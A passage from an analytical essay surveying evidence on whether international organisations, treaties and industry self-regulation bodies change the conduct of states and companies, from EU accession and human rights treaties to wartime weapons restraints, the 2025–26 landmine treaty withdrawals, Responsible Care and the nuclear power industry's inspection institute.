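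The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 are the most telling case, because many people expected them to move away from its positions. Most were former communist states that looked to Washington for their security. In 1995 they supported EU foreign policy declarations only about a quarter of the times they were invited to. In early 2003 the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland signed a letter backing the United States over Iraq. The French president, Jacques Chirac, called such support childish and dangerous, and reminded the candidates that they had fewer rights than members. After joining, they could follow Washington at much less risk, yet their speeches moved closer to the EU's. They also began to give development, climate change and African security as much attention as the six founding members did, although this gap had hardly narrowed before they joined.

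It is less clear that membership was the turning point. The ten had begun to move when they became candidates in the late 1990s. In the worldwide sample of 162 countries, the shift on the Russian scale was 0.13 for applicants and 0.22 for members, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Some of the shift may also have come from the EU moving toward the ten. Member governments comment on drafts of the EU speech, so after 2004 the ten could bring it closer to their own views.

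A new member also has ordinary reasons to talk differently. It helps pay for the EU's aid programmes, which gives its foreign minister a practical reason to mention development. Governments also give up very little by making a speech. One that talks about gender equality in New York may sincerely have adopted a new priority, but the speech does not show what it would sacrifice for that priority. Chelotti and colleagues limit their finding to the EU, which they chose partly because it is the organisation most likely to change its members.

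### What the promise of membership can buy

Studies of how countries prepared to join the EU give calculation a much larger role. The EU relied on conditionality, making benefits depend on compliance, and the largest benefit was membership. Judith Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, compared conditionality with persuasion and criticism in disputes over the treatment of ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. The prospect of membership motivated most of the policy changes. Advice from European institutions often shaped the details of a law, but advice alone seldom got the law passed when domestic opposition was strong.

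Frank Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, reached a similar conclusion about democracy and human rights in Central and Eastern Europe. Governments complied when the offer of EU or NATO membership was credible and the reforms did not threaten their hold on power. Whether compliance lasted depended largely on the country's political parties. A change of government made little difference if all the main parties wanted to join the West, but reform could stall or reverse after an election if some did not.

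This evidence covers the years before membership, when rewards are largest and contact with EU institutions is still fairly limited, so it cannot rule out that states change their minds after joining. Chelotti and colleagues examine that later period. If incentives alone explained compliance, new members should revert once they have gained membership, but they did not do so in their foreign policy speeches. However, the EU had asked relatively little of them in foreign policy, so they had less to undo than they would have had with a burdensome law on minority languages.

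The most uncomfortable result for constructivists comes from Liesbet Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few via International Socialization* (2005). Hooghe surveyed senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 1996 and 2002. If any organisation can socialise people, the Commission should, because its officials spend whole careers there and have a duty to serve Europe instead of their own countries. The officials supported European norms quite strongly, but their support had more to do with what they brought with them, such as party loyalties and experience of government at home, than with their time in Brussels.

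Hooghe's and Schimmelfennig's work belongs to the same project as *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, so these doubts came from scholars who had set out to find socialisation. A defender of the socialisation thesis could say that people who choose a career in the Commission already favour it and have little room to change. This is plausible, but it also means that Commission staff's strong European loyalties are poor evidence of socialisation.

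### Signing without changing

The evidence on human rights treaties is more discouraging. It tests whether a formal promise is a good sign that a state has accepted a norm. A government can ratify a treaty without much contact with anyone, so this evidence doesn't directly show what happens to officials who meet every week.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the number of women in parliament. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but for torture the difference was tiny. Writing later for general readers, Hathaway described the two groups as nearly impossible to tell apart.

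Ratifying countries also tend to be richer and more democratic. When Hathaway allowed for wealth, democracy, war and a country's record in the previous year, the ratifiers' advantage disappeared. Eight of ten tests of worldwide treaties showed no reliable relationship between ratification and conduct. The other two, on genocide and torture, linked ratification to worse records, but both results depended on whether the analysis allowed for fixed differences between countries. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratification brought no detectable improvement than that treaties make things worse. The exception was fully democratic countries, where ratification was associated with better practice.

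Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a similar pattern using data from 1976 to 1999 on six major treaties. They attribute it to decoupling, where a state's practice doesn't follow its official policy. Guatemala ratified its first major human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, yet its abuses were extreme in 1994 and 1995. They argue that ratification was an easy way to look respectable because the treaties had hardly any means of enforcement. It could even protect a government, because critics find it harder to put pressure on one that has already signed.

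Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's suggestion that ratification can make repression worse is less secure than their finding that it seldom helps. When they allowed for differences between years, the harmful effect fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In every version of the analysis, countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to have better human rights records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think that campaigners in these groups use the treaties to press governments to keep their commitments, much as in the spiral model.

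#### Would they have done it anyway?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that when states comply with treaties, this may not show that the treaties changed their behaviour. States choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer those that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A landlocked country, for example, could easily keep a promise not to build aircraft carriers. To measure a treaty's effect, one would have to compare what a state did with what it would have done without the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect agreements that demand a real sacrifice to need enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows with the sacrifice.

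The selection argument fits Hathaway's results fairly well. Ratifying countries look better in a simple comparison, but they lose this advantage once the analysis controls for country characteristics. The argument fits less well with governments like Guatemala's, which signed treaties with no apparent intention of keeping them. States may sign because they can comply without changing their behaviour, or because they expect no penalty for violating the treaty.

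The argument also applies to membership. Chelotti and colleagues partly answer it, because they compare each country with its own past and the 2004 entrants started far from EU positions. Weyrauch and Steinert rely on evidence that organisations form mainly along regional lines, and their result holds when they control for region. Neither answer covers a government that changes its mind for domestic reasons and then both reforms its police and starts joining organisations. The small improvement before joining suggests that this is not the main explanation, although a new government could easily join first and reform later.

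#### Are the records themselves misleading?

Hug and Wegmann (2014) contrasted the 153 states that had ratified the Convention against Torture with a widely used index that showed no substantial improvement in how governments treated people. This contrast depends on the index, and researchers usually build such indices from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. If monitors look harder and apply stricter standards each decade, a country that is slowly improving can receive the same score year after year.

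Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tried to check for this by measuring how much the State Department wrote about torture in a sample of 15 countries. They found no systematic increase after countries joined the torture convention. That makes it unlikely that ratification attracts extra scrutiny, but it does not rule out a standard that rises for all countries. Christopher Fariss (2014) estimated how the standard had changed and concluded that respect for human rights had improved over time. Weyrauch and Steinert use his corrected scores, which may partly explain why their findings are more positive than Hathaway's, though they also ask a different question.

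Simmons disputes the pessimistic reading in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, using statistics and case studies to argue that ratifying a human rights treaty improves a state's practice on average, mainly because citizens with a stake in the right can use the treaty at home. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, accept part of this. Treaties seem to work best in stable or consolidating democracies and where civil society is strong, and may fail with the worst abusers, who most need to change. Both sides agree that people inside the country bring about most of the improvement, but disagree about how often those people are in a position to do so.

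A state's bad conduct is also imperfect evidence of what it wants. A justice minister may sincerely want to end torture but have no control over the police. Countries with more effective bureaucracies comply better with the main treaty on civil and political rights, which is consistent with some states breaking their promises because they lack the capacity to keep them. The idea that governments ratify treaties for show assumes that they gain something by it, but there is surprisingly little evidence of tangible rewards.

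### What the evidence supports

The claim that states in the same structured organisations grow more alike is **well supported**. Studies using different methods have found this in votes, laws, speeches and human rights records. We can be about as confident that a large, credible reward such as EU membership can change a government's policy, and that a signature on a treaty is a poor guide to what a government will do. These findings are compatible, because states can take on some of their peers' habits over the years while ignoring many of the documents they sign.

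The evidence that some of this change outlasts the incentives is **suggestive**. The timing test and the UN speeches both support this conclusion, and they are more persuasive together than alone because they have different weaknesses. But the timing test rests on 37 exits, and the speeches are statements that are easy to make. Neither study can distinguish a government that has come to believe in a norm from one that has got used to it or still wants to be well thought of.

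No one has proved that international organisations commonly change what states want. The best evidence of persuasion still comes from individuals, and none of these studies separately examined states for which keeping a norm had come to be against their interests. A country that leaves a trade organisation loses some rewards for treating prisoners decently, but treating them decently does not usually make it vulnerable to a neighbour that tortures. A state that keeps to a weapons limit does become vulnerable if a rival ignores the limit, so its commitment would be tested much more severely.

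## When do states drop a norm because rivals threaten them?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic reason to expect a state to drop a norm when its rivals threaten it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after itself, and those that do so less well than their neighbours will suffer. States therefore watch their most successful rivals and copy what works. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 with the help of a professional general staff, and the other major powers of continental Europe soon copied the staff system, as did Japan. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz attributed this to their distance from the competition.

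Waltz took the idea from economics, where firms that ignore a better method lose money until they adopt it or close, so no one has to persuade them. He thought socialisation also made states more alike. Soviet diplomats, for instance, at first despised conventional diplomacy but were practising it within a few years. But when the norm is a restraint, competition and socialisation can have opposite effects. Contact with other states may convince a government that it should give up a weapon, while competition gives it a reason to copy a rival that has kept the weapon and gained by it.

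Waltz said that states which fail to copy successful rivals will suffer, but he did not say that every government will copy them, and he did not think his theory could predict particular decisions. Falling behind has also become less dangerous, because conquerors have wiped out very few states since 1945. And a state has reason to copy a forbidden practice only if the practice works, and soldiers often dispute that it does.

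### Three restraints in the Second World War

Before the Second World War, governments tried to limit three ways of fighting. A 1936 protocol prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, though several countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Governments also condemned the bombing of civilians, but never brought a detailed code into force. Jeffrey Legro compared the three in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997).

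The submarine rule failed first. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had mistaken the liner for an armed ship and acted against his orders. Germany denied responsibility, then relaxed its rules in stages. By August 1940 its submarines were sinking ships around Britain on sight.

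Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for the first months of the Second World War. In May 1940 British bombers began raiding industrial targets in the Ruhr. That August German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and Germany then made London its main target. By 1942 Britain was aiming at residential districts. Yet neither country used gas against the other, although each had large stocks and expected the other to use it.

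Legro found that the culture of each military organisation, meaning its beliefs about the right way to fight, explained the pattern better than how clear, well established and widely accepted each norm was. The submarine rule broke down even though it was at least as clear as the ban on gas. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, and its officers pressed for freedom to use it that way. The Royal Navy favoured battleships and had less interest in loosening the rule. The Royal Air Force had built its case for independence on strategic bombing, while the German air force gave more weight to supporting the army. Neither country's army much liked gas, which slowed troops down and fitted badly with their plans.

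Culture also affected how organisations responded to accidents. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas injured hundreds of people. Neither side treated this as the start of a gas war. By contrast, after a German submarine sank the *Athenia*, the German navy kept pressing for fewer restrictions.

Culture is hard to separate from circumstances. Germany had far fewer surface warships than Britain and depended less on overseas trade, so its navy had good strategic reasons to favour submarines. The bombing case is stronger evidence for Legro, because British leaders feared Germany's air force was more powerful and so had reason to put off an exchange of raids. The United States is a harder case for him. Its navy had trained submarine crews mainly to fight warships, but ordered unrestricted attacks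 on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg took British and American practice into account and did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rule.

Military organisations can also change what a norm requires. According to *The Most Humane of All Weapons*, a study of American air doctrine, air force officers between the wars first committed to precision bombing and then justified it as a way to protect civilians. This strengthened the norm but shifted its emphasis from how many civilians died to how carefully crews aimed.

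### Fear of retaliation or a taboo?

Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas, since each feared that the other would reply in kind. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve gas, which the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had it too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind.

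Deterrence does not explain every case. In their chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese forces, although it would have helped militarily and Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use such weapons first, even though the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Deterrence might still explain this case, because using gas in the Pacific might have led Germany to use it in Europe, but that explanation is less convincing for the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, which Price and Tannenwald also cite.

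Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), makes a similar argument about why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She describes a taboo, a widely shared belief that using them first would be wrong, which did not yet exist when the United States bombed Hiroshima. During the Korean War, the United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, and North Korea had no nuclear weapons. American officials worried about a lack of suitable targets and about Soviet reactions, but also about how the world would judge them. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They plainly did not share it, so at that point it restrained them by making nuclear use politically damaging. By the Vietnam War, Tannenwald argues, many senior officials thought using nuclear weapons was wrong,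 and by the 1991 Gulf War officials hardly treated it as an option.

This is close to the path from calculation to internalisation, but officials also had practical reasons for restraint. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little use in Vietnam and might provoke nuclear attacks on American bases. Before the 1991 war, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and learnt that seriously damaging one dispersed armoured division would take many small nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have feared setting a precedent that a future enemy would follow.

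Public opinion gives the nuclear taboo only limited support. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy an imagined terrorist bomb laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Officials may be more reluctant than the public because they know more about the consequences, or because they have spent their careers among people who regard nuclear weapons as unusable. On the evidence so far, deterrence explains much of the restraint between nuclear powers, and the taboo is most useful for explaining restraint towards countries that could not retaliate.

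### The return of the landmine

The landmine ban demands more than the norms against using gas or nuclear weapons, because members must destroy their stocks. They promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026), so there is no exception for a country under attack.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (2025) reported that Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, made a similar announcement on 1 April. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. After the required six months' notice, the three Baltic withdrawals took effect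 on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

Some of their closest partners disagreed. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, said it regretted Finland's decision, and its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for others to use mines again. Sweden has also stayed in the treaty. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), predicts that Sweden's strict reading of the treaty will complicate its close military cooperation with Finland.

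Ukraine remains a member of the treaty but told the United Nations that it had suspended it while the war lasts. Canada and the UN reply that the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift. Ukraine also cannot leave quickly, because a country at war can withdraw only once the war ends.

Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). Euronews reports that Finland and Poland plan to make millions of mines (*Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots*, 2026). Campaigners have objected, including Overton, who warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections (2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*).

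Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals cannot have caused that rise, because none took effect before the last week of the year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes much of it to Myanmar's civil war and to Syrians returning to mined land. The treaty still has 162 members, as many as in 2017, because other countries have joined, most recently Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. So far, all the withdrawals have come from one threatened region.

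#### Did membership make any difference?

The five countries had belonged to the treaty for between thirteen and twenty-two years, long enough for some internalisation if membership alone could produce it. They also stayed for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and for more than ten after it seized Crimea. In explaining Finland's withdrawal, FOI's study gives most weight to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine, and also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States. On that account, Finland left when it came to think that it needed mines, so attachment to the norm might have contributed to the delay but is not needed to explain it.

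The parliamentary votes also suggest that few politicians felt bound by the norm. Finland's parliament voted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty by 157 to 18, Estonia's by 81 to 1 and Lithuania's by 107 to none. Finland had joined only in 2012, well after most of Europe, because its army relied on mines to defend a long land border.

Membership also slowed rearmament by requiring states to destroy their mines. Finland had destroyed about a million to comply with the treaty, and will not start to replace them until almost three years after announcing its withdrawal. Membership would have caused this delay even if nobody in the Finnish government had believed in the treaty.

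The norm shaped how the five justified leaving. They pointed to an exceptional threat rather than calling mines ordinary weapons, said they would still respect humanitarian law, and waited out the notice period. Finland's military has said the mines will stay in storage in peacetime, according to a Politico story relayed by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, such justifications are evidence that the norm still exists, but a government that wants to keep its allies' goodwill would offer them whether or not it believed them. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* argues more generally that humanitarian norms make a weapon politically harder to choose but do not always prevent its use.

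The history of withdrawals from international organisations suggests that the five might return. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and finds that about half of the countries later rejoined. It also finds that leaving damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner, and that withdrawals tend to cluster in periods of geopolitical turmoil. But most of the countries it studied were bargaining for changes to an organisation. The five left because they wanted the weapon, and they are unlikely to rejoin while they still think they need it.

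Norway is the closest available comparison, since it also borders Russia but has kept the norm. It hosted the 1997 negotiations that produced the treaty's text, and its leaders may see the ban as part of what their country stands for. Mines would probably also be less useful to Norway than to Finland, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland.

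### The conditions under which a costly norm survives

| Restraint | Did the rival hold back? | Could the other side reply in kind? | Did the armed forces want the weapon? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1939–40 | At first | Only partly, as Germany relied less on shipping | Yes, in Germany | Failed within a year |
| Bombing of cities by Britain and Germany | At first | Yes | Yes, especially in Britain | Failed in stages |
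| Gas between Britain and Germany | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Held |
| American use of nuclear weapons after 1945 | Yes | Sometimes | Some commanders did | Held |
| Landmines in the five countries | No | Only after leaving the treaty | Increasingly | Abandoned |

Mutual restraint matters because a state that holds back alone bears the whole burden of the norm. Russia's neighbours saw from its use of mines in Ukraine that it would not match their restraint. But mutual restraint may be only temporary if one side's armed forces are eager to end it, as happened with bombing.

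**Fear of retaliation** helped to prevent gas warfare, but when cities were bombed, each side's reprisals gave the other a reason to go further. Retaliation probably protects a norm best when both sides expect it to be severe and neither has yet broken the rule.

**Visible breaches** make it easier to direct retaliation and blame. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining in war, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple limit that enemies can keep to without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would leave them arguing about how much and where. The submarine rule was clearly worded, but breaches were open to dispute because merchant ships carried guns and reported submarines by radio, so a submarine captain could claim that his target had lost its protection. Bomber crews who missed a factory and hit houses could likewise say that they had not meant to.

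**Doubtful usefulness** comes closest to distinguishing the restraints that held from those that failed. Wrage, in a paper on compliance with norms of aerial bombing, suggests that states observe new norms when these align with their interests in some important way, and otherwise comply rarely or briefly. But a norm can also affect what seems useful. An army that considers gas improper may not train with it, and its generals will then correctly report that they could not use it well.

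With so few cases, and several conditions often present at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The landmine case shows what can happen when two of them disappear together. Campaigners had won over many governments in the 1990s partly by arguing that mines had little military value, a factual claim that a later war could call into question. Once the five governments decided that mines were useful and saw Russia using them freely, they had lost two reasons for restraint. Britain and Germany had kept the norm against gas while holding stocks of it in reserve, but the five governments could not do the same with mines because they had destroyed theirs.

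## Have industry bodies changed the conduct of competing companies?

Companies are a closer comparison for AI developers than states are. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals risks losing customers rather than territory, and it can go out of business, whereas states rarely cease to exist. It also answers to a government that can order it to change. For companies, the nearest equivalent to an international organisation is an industry body, a group of competing companies that sets or promotes common standards. Researchers have closely studied two such bodies, one in the chemical industry and one in nuclear power, along with an environmental standard that companies in any industry can adopt.

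### Why companies in one field grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main cause. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government that issues its licences or a customer that buys half its output. Mimetic pressure is the pressure to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, since engineers who trained in the same departments take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

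States face similar pressures. A company that gives in to a powerful customer is like a government that passes a law to get into the EU. Managers who copy a competitor resemble the Chinese diplomats who copied other delegations in Geneva. Professional training instils norms, as it does in the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle. Persuasion by argument has no exact match among these pressures, because an engineer may absorb a rule at university without hearing the case against it.

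Organisations can become more alike without behaving any better. DiMaggio and Powell expected these pressures to spread even practices that nobody had shown to be effective, so a company might appoint a safety director because its rivals have one, then give the director little to do. Competitors may also converge on a standard low enough to suit all of them. An oil industry representative described this problem to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011 on the previous year's spill. According to the representative, safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had increasingly been set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach.

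### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and the government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

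Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, but the code required little. It listed more than a hundred management practices and let companies choose their own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that a programme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the code.

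King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. If members shamed laggards, absorbed new values and taught one another better methods, they should have cut pollution faster than non-members. If some companies joined to use the code as cover for poor performance, members should have cut it more slowly.

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories have to file each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry.

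Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is safer to conclude that the code had no detectable benefit than that it did harm. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in their sector, which would make sense if some joined to deflect criticism. Or they may have only looked dirtier because they reported their releases more accurately.

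The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members cut theirs faster, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the norm spread through public pressure rather than contact among members. A new federal air pollution law in 1990 could also have contributed to the faster cuts.

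The code seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. This may help explain the poor results on pollution. Unlike fishermen who agree to catch less to protect the fish they live on, chemical companies were protecting the public's opinion of them, which King and Lenox observe a trade association can improve without solving the underlying problem.

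#### Accidents and outside audits

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define an accident as one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 accidents.

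The larger estimate depends on a statistical assumption that may not hold. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and other firms, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the pressure each firm faced from pollution regulators. This works only if that pressure had no effect of its own on accidents, but a company under scrutiny for its pollution may well become more careful in general. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year, so the code may have prevented a worthwhile number of accidents.

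The same two economists found that the code made members' pollution worse, according to the review in Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014). One likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Members may have wanted to learn how to prevent accidents but not to pay for cleaner air. The benefit for safety may also have been temporary. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the early effect had worn off or other companies had caught up.

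Critics blamed the lack of independent checks. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified by outside auditors.

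*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compares 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports the same result for emissions at 821 plants.

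One explanation is that the auditors were checking compliance with a code that no longer required much beyond the law. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond the law in 1988 but only 25 per cent did by 2002, because regulation had caught up. The auditors also certified management practices rather than results, so a company could pass with a well-run waste programme even if its waste had hardly fallen.

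### Grades in front of one's peers

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. Executives feared that another accident anywhere could end the industry, and Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this shared danger. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The book, the first detailed account of what followed, presents the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation.

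The oil spill commission examined the institute in 2010 as a possible model for offshore drilling. By then 26 utilities were running 104 reactors at 66 sites. About 20 inspectors visited each site for two weeks every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company under review. The institute avoided checklists because it did not want staff to treat safety as box-ticking. According to the commission, it spelt out what it means to hold a particular job and how someone in that job should behave, which is close to March and Olsen's account of norm-based reasoning.

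Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the 26 chief executives met in a private room, where the institute's president revealed every site's grade. An executive responsible for a site with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but the institute had not given one since the late 1980s. In one chief executive's view, the meeting focused all the industry's top executives on the poor performer, and other utilities might offer to lend staff to help fix the problems. At a larger dinner, the institute named and congratulated only the sites with a 1.

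The grades also affected insurance premiums, because nuclear utilities insured one another through a mutual company that charged the best-graded sites less. No utility had ever left the institute, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would have risked losing its cover. An executive who improved a plant after the annual meeting may have been embarrassed, worried about premiums or convinced that the inspectors were right, and better performance would look the same in each case.

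The institute's power became clear at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. The institute sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner did not do enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by the institute then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs. Disapproval from industry peers had not fixed the plant in more than two years, but it helped to remove these executives once the regulator had closed the plant.

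The oil spill commission concluded that the institute appeared to have improved safety. Since the 1980s the industry had significantly reduced emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents by a factor of six. This evidence is weaker than the studies of Responsible Care, although the outcome was better. Every utility belonged to the institute, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and Three Mile Island also frightened managers and brought stricter regulation. The institute also missed some dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

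Utilities had the unusual advantage of hardly competing with one another. Most had local monopolies with government-regulated prices, so they could teach a neighbouring utility to run its reactor better without losing customers.

### A standard that customers ask for

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, first published in 1996. To be certified, a company must write an environmental policy, set its own targets, identify the laws that apply to it and have an outside auditor examine how it manages all this. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limits on pollution, but it has had outside certification from the start.

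Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, describe the standard as a club. All members, and only members, can benefit from its good name, which gives companies a reason to join instead of making the same changes alone. In a study of about 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. Their book *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) reports that members also pollute less on average, although the value of the certificate's reputation varies with the political and economic setting. Other research in Li and colleagues' review links the standard to better environmental performance, with the largest gains among early adopters.

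Companies that already obey the law find certification easier, so researchers have to separate the standard's effect from existing differences between the companies that adopt it and those that don't. The compliance result is also limited evidence of peer pressure, because it measures obedience to government rules. If an auditor finds that a plant has overlooked a legal requirement, its managers have a reason to act before a government inspector notices, even without peer pressure.

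Customers helped to spread the standard. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt it within a few years, which gave them a commercial reason to do so. This is what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure. It works like the EU's conditionality for applicant countries, except that the reward is a contract. A supplier can meet the condition without caring about the environment.

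### What the more successful cases had in common

| | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong, as the public did not tell companies apart | Very strong, as one accident could threaten every plant | Limited to the certificate's good name |
| Direct rivalry | Yes | Little | Yes, but the certificate can help to win customers |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with compulsory outside audits from 2005 | Two weeks on site every two years, partly by peers | Outside auditors |
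| Penalties | Expulsion in theory | Embarrassment, higher premiums and a report to the regulator | Loss of the certificate and sometimes of contracts |
| State backing | General laws on pollution and safety | A regulator that could close plants | General laws on pollution |
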